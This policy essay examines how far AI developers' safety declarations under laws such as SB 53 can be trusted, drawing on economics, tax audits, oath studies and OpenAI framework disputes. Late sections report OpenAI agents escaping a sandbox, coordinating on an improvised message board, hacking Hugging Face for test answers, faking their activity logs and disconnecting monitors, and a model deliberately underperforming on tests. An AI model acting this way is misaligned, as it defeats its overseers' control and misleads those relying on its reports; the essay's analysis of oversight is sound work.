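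Suppose a model's safety can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator grants freedom equal to the safety it expects, and the developer always wants 0.1 more than the model's actual safety. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the freedom granted and the freedom it wants. The developer can then credibly report only whether safety is below or above 0.3. If safety is exactly 0.3, the developer wants a freedom of 0.4. The regulator would grant 0.15 after the lower report and 0.65 after the higher one, which are equally far from 0.4, so the developer is indifferent between them. A developer whose model is below 0.3 does better with the lower report, and one whose model is above 0.3 does better with the higher. If the developer wants only 0.05 too much, it can credibly distinguish three levels of safety. If it wants 0.25 or more too much, no report is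 credible.

A developer's unsupported declaration may therefore convey only a broad verdict such as "very low risk", even if its staff know much more. A more precise estimate would not help, because readers would have no better reason to believe it.

The outcome changes when developers can prove what they declare. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose each of the three developers can publish a test result that it can't fake. If all of them stay silent, customers assume each is a 2, the average, so the developer with a 3 gains by publishing. Customers then know that the two silent developers average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Customers can now infer that the last silent developer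 has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leads to full disclosure without a law requiring it.

Unravelling fails at the first step if readers can't check the results. When the best developer publishes its 3, the others publish a 3 too, so the best one gains nothing by going first. Most readers of a system card can't check the results because they can't rerun tests on the developer's internal versions of the model.

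Even tests that can't be faked don't guarantee full disclosure. Suppose a developer loses 0.6, in the same units, by publishing a result, perhaps because this reveals commercial secrets. The developer with a 3 still publishes because it gains 1. The developer with a 2 would gain only 0.5, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell it from the developer with a 1.

Customers also need to know that a silent developer has run the test and is withholding the result. If only half of developers have run the test, and customers can't tell which half, a developer that scored 1 can pass as one that hasn't tested. The silent group then has an average score of 1.75, so that developer does far better by staying silent than by publishing. This is a good argument for laws that require particular tests, because a developer that must run a test can't claim not to know the result. SB 53 does less, because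 it leaves the choice of tests largely to developers.

Kartik describes these two approaches as the extremes of a continuum. Penalties for lying move a regime away from cheap talk, but the same penalty doesn't deter everyone. In the example, the developer with a 1 gains 2 if customers take its model for a 3, while the developer with a 2 gains only 1. An expected penalty of 1.5 would keep the second developer honest but not the first. A fine that deters a typical developer may therefore fail to deter the one with the most dangerous model, because that developer has the most to gain from a false declaration.

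### Paying less for owning up

A regulator can also reduce the penalty for developers who admit violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of enforcement and found two advantages. The authorities save resources because they don't have to detect people who come forward, and those people face a definite sanction instead of the risk of a larger one.

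A developer that stays silent about a reportable incident faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $129 million, an expected loss of $12.9 million. A regulator could instead charge it $12 million if it reports the incident. The developer would rather pay that, and because the incident still costs it almost as much, it has nearly the same reason to prevent the next one. Charging nothing would bring in more reports, but it would also remove part of the reason to be careful.

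The offer works only if reporting doesn't trigger the losses that the developer was trying to avoid. If the report becomes public and the developer loses $128 million of business, reporting costs about ten times as much as staying silent, whatever the regulator charges. This is an argument for keeping incident reports confidential, as California, New York and Illinois do, which otherwise looks like a favour to the companies. However, confidentiality also means that customers and the public learn less.

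Leniency also works only if developers face a credible threat of being caught. A developer that is sure nobody will find out has no reason to come forward and pay even a small fine, so self-reporting can't replace a regulator's own investigations.

### What tax returns reveal

Tax offices have far more experience with declarations than AI regulators do, and they have run experiments. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them for the first year and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

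The audits showed that honesty depended heavily on whether a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had reported the same income. Kleven and colleagues found an evasion rate of 0.3 per cent for income that a third party had also reported to the authorities, and 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95 per cent of all income, so the overall rate was only around 2 per cent. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reports than to moral reluctance to cheat.

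People with self-reported income may differ from wage earners in other ways, so the gap between 0.3 and 37 per cent doesn't by itself prove that third-party reports cause honesty. The evidence on audits is stronger because people were chosen for audit at random. Kleven and colleagues found that people declared substantially more self-reported income after an audit, presumably because they thought detection was more likely. The letters also increased it, and had a larger effect when they stated a higher probability of an audit, as the formula predicts when p rises. Since p is the probability that the declarant perceives, a regulator that audits in secret loses some of the effect.

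American figures show the same pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), from the US Internal Revenue Service, puts these misreporting rates on different kinds of income:

| Kind of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Third parties report it and withhold the tax (mainly wages) | 1% |
| Third parties report it but do not withhold the tax | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting (such as the income of sole proprietors) | 55% |

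The IRS has since projected its estimates to 2022. In those projections, income with little or no third-party reporting accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion that individuals fail to pay by underreporting, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. The 2023 update is late, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, points out that the IRS lacks the data to fully represent some kinds of noncompliance in these estimates.

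The drop from 6 to 1 per cent matters here because withholding resembles a check before release. The employer deducts the tax before paying wages, so the employee never holds the money and has less to gain from a false return. But most of the improvement, from 55 to 6 per cent, comes when a second source starts to report the same income.

A frontier developer's safety declaration is closer to a sole proprietor's tax return than to an employee's, because the recipient usually has no second report to compare it with. It could get one for some claims. For example, a cloud company could tell the regulator how much computing a developer had rented, and an outside laboratory could send its results to the regulator and the developer at the same time. Second reports would probably work less well here than they do for wages. Two competent testers can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous,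 whereas an employer and an employee report the same number. A tester that depends on the developer for its fees also has a reason to judge the model leniently.

### Oaths and solemn wording

The incentive formula leaves out conscience. Most people dislike lying, and the "morally binding" White House accord relies on a similar reluctance. If a solemn promise made people more truthful, asking for one would be a safeguard that takes very little effort.

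For several years, researchers seemed to have found a simple way to make declarations more truthful. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues published a study in which people reported more honestly when they signed a statement of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. Other papers cited the study hundreds of times, and governments around the world tried the idea. All five researchers later joined two others to test it again. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) ran six experiments with 5,794 people in total and found no effect. One directly repeated the first original experiment, with 1,235 participants instead of 101.

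The original study also included mileage reports from 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Data Colada, a blog that examines research methods, found very strong evidence that somebody had fabricated these data. Customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Thousands of people had supposedly written down their mileage by hand without rounding it, and half of the records were near-copies of the other half, in a different typeface. The data don't show who did it. The journal retracted the study in September 2021, according to Mazar (2023), one of its authors. Data Colada credits the discovery to the data being posted online with the 2020 paper. Until then, readers had accepted the study's description of its data without checking it.

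Those experiments compared two places for a signature, so they did not settle whether a promise is better than no promise. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested that with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned a little money in a sorting task, reported their earnings and paid 35 per cent of the reported amount as a "tax" that went to the Red Cross. They could lie without consequence. Some took no oath, and the others took one of 21 oaths.

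People declared an average of 82.3 per cent of their income without an oath and 86.2 per cent with one. Ten of the 21 oaths raised this share by a statistically significant amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath, in which participants promised to give honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", reduced the share of people who cheated from 31.3 to 18.5 per cent. An oath stating that misreporting was forbidden was almost as effective.

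Making the oath more solemn added little. People who swore "upon my honor" declared 84.5 per cent, slightly less than those who took the plain oath, and appeals to trust or good character didn't help much either. The oaths that worked best stated exactly what people were promising or what the rules were. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that such wording leaves less room for excuses. The ranking of the oaths is uncertain, however, because none was significantly better than the plain one after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

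Other experiments also suggest, with varying strength, that honesty oaths reduce dishonesty. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a truth-telling oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56 to 41 per cent, although the evidence for this overall effect was statistically weak. The oath had more effect on lies that hurt the other player than on lies that benefited both. Across the studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, the average effect was small, and in one study people who took the oath cheated more.

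All of this evidence concerns individuals with very little at stake. From the totals that Zickfeld and colleagues report, the average participant owed about 24 pence in tax. Even with so little to gain and nothing to fear, a quarter of the participants were dishonest. In Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who did not take part in the study, says researchers still need to test the effective oaths in the field. A developer's declaration may involve millions of dollars, and the person who signs it may never have seen the test logs, so a promise of honesty is a weak reason to believe it.

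## How the wording decides whether a declaration can be proved false

A fine deters a developer only if somebody can show that its declaration was false, and whether they can depends partly on the wording. Developers declare four kinds of things: present facts, processes they have followed, judgements and promises. Each kind takes different evidence to disprove.

### Four kinds of claim

A statement of present fact is the easiest to disprove. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that the company encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, and one unencrypted copy would prove this false.

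Even here, a small change of wording matters. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first broken out of a test environment. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure and isolated, and added, "It was not." OpenAI had worded its May document more carefully: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means that models run in a closed-off environment with limited outgoing connections. The escape showed that the environment wasn't secure, but it doesn't disprove the May sentence, because "sandboxed" describes a precaution that was in place, even though it failed.

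Claims about processes can be checked against records such as logs, timesheets and invoices. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the model's safeguards. If the timesheets showed 500 hours, the claim would be false. But a true process claim may prove less than readers assume. The testers worked with two earlier models, GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, as OpenAI disclosed further down the card. The company also counted a simulated cyberattack as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that scores "80% passed" may succeed in fewer than 80 per cent of its attempts.

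Whether a judgement can be proved false depends largely on its verb. One demonstration of the model working alone for long enough would disprove "The model lacks long-range autonomy." "The model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy" is a claim about the tests, so it stays true whatever the model does later. "We do not yet have evidence" of autonomy is a claim about what the company knows, so disproving it would probably take internal messages or a witness.

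The most important judgement in OpenAI's documents is that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. For GPT-5.3-Codex, testers submitted 21 attempts at a universal jailbreak, which is one that works on many different forbidden requests. Six worked completely and 14 partly. Britain's AI Security Institute built another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised because it had other layers of protection and could detect and ban abusers. It may well have been right, but OpenAI didn't specify in the card how many jailbreaks would have been too many, so no test result could have contradicted its judgement. A challenger would have to show that the company didn't believe what it wrote or had no reasonable basis for it, and California's law makes an exception for good faith.

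A promise is broken if its condition is met and the promised action doesn't follow, so both the condition and the action have to be clear. "We will not deploy the model until the risk is sufficiently minimised" is only as clear as the meaning of "sufficiently minimised". Some sentences that look like promises commit the company to nothing. OpenAI writes in its May document that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which remains true even if it never asks any. OpenAI also wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we expect to further update" the document before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical using the 2025 definition. It broke no promise, because it had only said that it expected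 to update the framework first.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. For this rating, a table in the Preparedness Framework describes the risk in one column and lists the required safeguards in the next.

The safeguards column for High cybersecurity includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These are protections in case the model itself acts against OpenAI's intentions while the company's staff use it. Autonomy appears only in the risk column, which describes how a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk.

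The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

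The two sides hardly disagree about what OpenAI did. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It wrote in the card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, where the framework requires it to set out its protections. If the critics read the rule correctly, OpenAI's own card provides most of the evidence needed to prove the violation.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards are presumably meant to address the risks listed beside them, and the only listed risk from a misaligned model depends on autonomy. Long before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, included misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but added "probably".

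A second table in the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. Under "Long-range Autonomy", it already requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model with that capability is rated High in any category. The line about cybersecurity adds almost nothing to that rule on OpenAI's reading, but has a clear purpose on the critics' reading, because a model that is good at hacking is better able to escape its controls. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article, that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. The critics' reading is more natural, though OpenAI's is not absurd.

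The choice of reading also decides who has the burden of proof. OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a safeguards report can include. On the critics' reading, the company could still have used the model widely if it had made that argument in a report and its internal Safety Advisory Group had accepted it. On OpenAI's reading, it needed no report until somebody established that the model was autonomous.

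Nobody had a good way to establish that. OpenAI admitted in the card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results.

The other evidence in the card is mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other challenges, it often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to. But OpenAI wrote that its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model still making meaningful progress after tens of hours of work.

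OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. It wasn't sure the model deserved a High rating, but gave it one as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model could automate entire cyberattacks. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. The two abilities overlap so much that it is hard to see how OpenAI could be confident the model lacked long-range autonomy when it couldn't rule out that the model could automate cyberattacks. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

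The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

In May OpenAI made the Frontier Governance Framework its official framework under SB 53. It repeats the definition of High cybersecurity capability almost word for word, but leaves out the disputed rule about misalignment safeguards. It describes most of its levels for loss of control as "exploratory". OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. But a regulator who wanted to enforce the disputed rule today would first have to show that it was still part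 of the framework SB 53 requires the company to follow.

The argument resumed after the Hugging Face hack, in which the models reportedly acted on their own for days. The Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. The hack doesn't prove the February judgement false, because the models were newer and more capable, but it does suggest that such a judgement can go out of date within months. OpenAI also reported in July that a model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that its existing tests missed, which is a reason to distrust proxy tests designed for shorter tasks.

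### When is development halted?

The hack raised a second question of wording, about what counts as the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given a general goal. The Midas Project's founder thought the hacking models had plainly reached this level, but told Nolan that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. The word "many" also leaves room for dispute.

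At the Critical level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified" good enough safeguards and security standards. Read literally, this promise lets development resume once OpenAI has written the standards, even if nothing yet meets them. Another passage requires actual safeguards during development, but these too only have to be good enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

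Astra was the first test of this promise. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold on 18 August while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, and it released Astra two days later.

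The delays were real, and OpenAI says they were expensive. But development never stopped entirely, so a critic could say the company broke its promise. OpenAI could answer that the promise applied only once it had concluded the model was Critical, and that the safeguards were ready by then. Neither side can prove its case, because the framework doesn't define "development" or specify when the halt begins.

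### Amendments and competitors

A developer that writes its own standard can also change it. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked "Model Autonomy" as a separate danger. In April 2025, OpenAI split up the category and moved long-range autonomy to a list of "research categories", explaining that its account of the threat was not yet mature enough. Ten months later, it exempted itself from a safeguard because a model lacked long-range autonomy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the company's own list of changes because it was incomplete.

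OpenAI's current rule, like SB 53, allows 30 days to publish material changes. A developer could therefore relax a requirement on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new text on 31 March. Until then, the public would be judging the release by rules that no longer applied.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the strictest promise of this kind, that the company would put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a given capability. Gallagher reports that to satisfy SB 53, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document shortly before the law took effect, and that this document defined risk levels but attached no binding precautions to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy. It made the change openly, so it did not have to break the promise or make a false statement.

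In its framework, Google promises new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but Google decides what counts as material. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Most people would call that increase material. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk tests, Google first replied that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that it had run additional ones.

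A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret than vague wording. xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The conflict was obvious, so xAI had to argue that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time. That may be a coincidence, but a published limit gives a developer a number to aim just below.

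OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay "more protective" than the competitor. This is partly reasonable, because holding back one dangerous model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already available. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI announced the change, but OpenAI itself judges the effect on overall risk.

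The standard for sufficient safeguards could also fall without any announcement if a competitor is careless. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

### The case for flexible wording

Strict promises can distort the judgements that trigger them, because a company that faces a ruinous pause if it admits that a model is dangerous has a strong reason not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has said that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

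Precise tests also go out of date. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. By then, a promise tied to a score on the old test could not have distinguished Astra from a stronger model. Precautions can become outdated too. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its largest training runs, and a framework that prescribed exactly that monitoring would have been inadequate. The policy analyst Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of prescription a possible strength for the same reason.

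These are good reasons to let developers replace a test, but they don't justify leaving out what result would count as a failure. A developer can also change its method and still announce the new one before seeing the results.

### A vague declaration, rewritten

OpenAI's spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations". A version that outsiders could check might read as follows, with invented details.

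> We tested the model our staff now use. From 12 to 23 January we ran it five times on each of the 40 tasks in the annex, without human help, and we report all 200 runs. A skilled engineer needs at least eight hours for each task. The model completed the task in 14 runs. On 5 January we published our rule that 20 or more would count as long-range autonomy, so we conclude that the model lacks this ability. If a repeat of the test reaches 20, we will suspend internal use within 72 hours, until we have published a misalignment safeguards report.

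| Claim | Kind | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the model that the company tested | Present fact | The two models' files don't match |
| The company ran 200 tests without help and reported them all | Process | Logs show missing runs or human help |
| The model lacks long-range autonomy, as defined | Judgement | A repeat of the test produces 20 or more completed runs |
| The company will suspend internal use | Promise | Staff are still using the model 73 hours after such a result |

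An outsider would still need access to the model, the tasks and the logs. A model could also fail the tasks on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. The limit of 20 is also a judgement, and experts could reasonably call it too high. But the developer would have had to choose the limit a week before the tests began, much as medical researchers register what they will measure before a trial, so it could not have raised the limit to 30 after seeing a score of 25.

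## How false or broken declarations come to light

Precise wording makes a declaration easier to disprove, but someone still has to find the evidence. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, predicts that enforcement of California's law will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The best-known failure so far came to light differently, when the victim of a hack noticed it in July 2026.

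### Reading what companies publish

Anyone can compare a developer's promises with its publications. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments this way, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The White House had set no criteria for judging whether a company had kept its commitments, so Wang and colleagues split the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two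 of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, and all four then settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, while Apple came last with 13.3. The weakest area was protection of model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 per cent for this area in their summary but 22.9 per cent in their results, because they give Palantir zero in the first figure and full marks in the second.

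A company could score zero and still have kept its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a security team has good reasons not to describe how it catches disloyal staff. OpenAI got no point for detecting insider threats. It may have had no such programme, or it may have had one and not disclosed it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that companies could disclose more without harming themselves, since each security indicator had been met by at least one company.

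A point also proves less than it seems to, because it rests on the company's own word. A company that made up an insider-threat programme and described it well would score higher than one that ran a real programme in secret. Some points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta's work with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

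The method works best when a company explains how it thinks it has kept a promise, because the explanation alone can be enough to show that the claim is weak, as in these two cases. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing more than was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that they covered its AI systems.

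Later studies have scored the promises themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, and none scored above 35 per cent. A low score means that a company promised little or explained its methods poorly, but the company could still keep every promise it made. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine leading developers in its AI Safety Index. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the latest edition as of July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Readers can reliably catch such changes if they keep the old version of the document.

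They can also notice when a document is missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card, a short equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining to TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Anyone could see that the documents were missing, but whether the companies had to publish them depended on what "experimental" and "frontier" meant.

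A stronger case concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra contain no tiers. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, alleges at least three violations. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied and that the framework explains how its existing practices fit the regulations.

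The missing tiers don't prove that OpenAI never assigned any. But SB 53 also requires the report on each model to summarize such assessments, so if OpenAI assigned tiers and left them out, that would be a different violation. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that its tests under the older Preparedness Framework are the required assessments under another name. That argument might work for hacking, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

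The Midas Project found this without special access, by comparing several long documents. That comparison would not have shown whether OpenAI ran its published tests as described.

### What employees know

Employees can see failed tests and objections that managers overruled. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks, and it requires anonymous reporting channels and notices of staff members' rights, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

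The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A product engineer who notices that a system card misdescribes a test would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still offer some protection, but it covers employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency, so the gap matters more when an engineer sees something dangerous but legal.

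Legal protection for whistleblowers also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, to federal authorities and to people inside the company who have the authority to act. It does not mention journalists or outside testers. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, but not in New York's RAISE Act or the Seoul commitments.

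On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

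Outsiders can't tell from the two accounts who is right. A company needs rules about sensitive information, since a safety researcher may know how to defeat its safeguards, and a person can break those rules while raising a legitimate concern. But whoever is right, an OpenAI employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a misleading test result now has reason to worry about losing their job.

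Anonymity may do little to protect staff who report a false declaration. If three people ran a test and a complaint describes its unpublished results, the company will suspect those three. Staff find it easier to express a general worry alongside many others. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, Mission Local reports. Such a letter is a useful warning about the industry, but it gives a regulator no evidence that a particular declaration is false.

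### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had suffered a break-in involving more than 17,000 automated actions. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents were responsible.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks and placed them in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. According to Mission Local, around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 of them joined the attack.

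The escape did not disprove the careful wording about sandboxes in OpenAI's framework, but the company had also given assurances about supervision. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November, the company assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. That is the state's paraphrase, and the exact words will matter in court. If the paraphrase is fair, this assurance looks harder to defend than the wording about sandboxes, because a company with constant oversight should have noticed an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

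In two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face, the company noticed it before OpenAI did. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own account is that it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, 15 state attorneys general give a slightly different sequence, in which Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

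The letter cites press reports that an agent had earlier left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that some earlier tests had ended with monitoring systems disconnected. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The state alleges that the company ignored or missed such warning signs. To a regulator, OpenAI's assurance was knowingly false if it ignored the signs, but the company may have believed what it told the public if it missed them. Hugging Face could show that the containment had failed, but it could not know what anyone at OpenAI had believed.

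OpenAI brought in outsiders to investigate. John Lindsay, who works on security at the company, told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that the investigation was "not a mark your own homework exercise". According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he said the security firm CrowdStrike was helping with the response while METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studied the agents' behaviour. He blamed an unusual combination of the improvised message channel, an unusually persistent model that OpenAI used only internally, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. He also said OpenAI had stopped the tests and completely redesigned the environment.

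METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. Their review was valuable because it revealed that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But it covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood had also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded, so the review could not test the assurance that mattered most.

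The company did not have to report any of this to California. At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. There was no sign of death, injury or catastrophic damage, which the law mostly requires for an incident to be reportable. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

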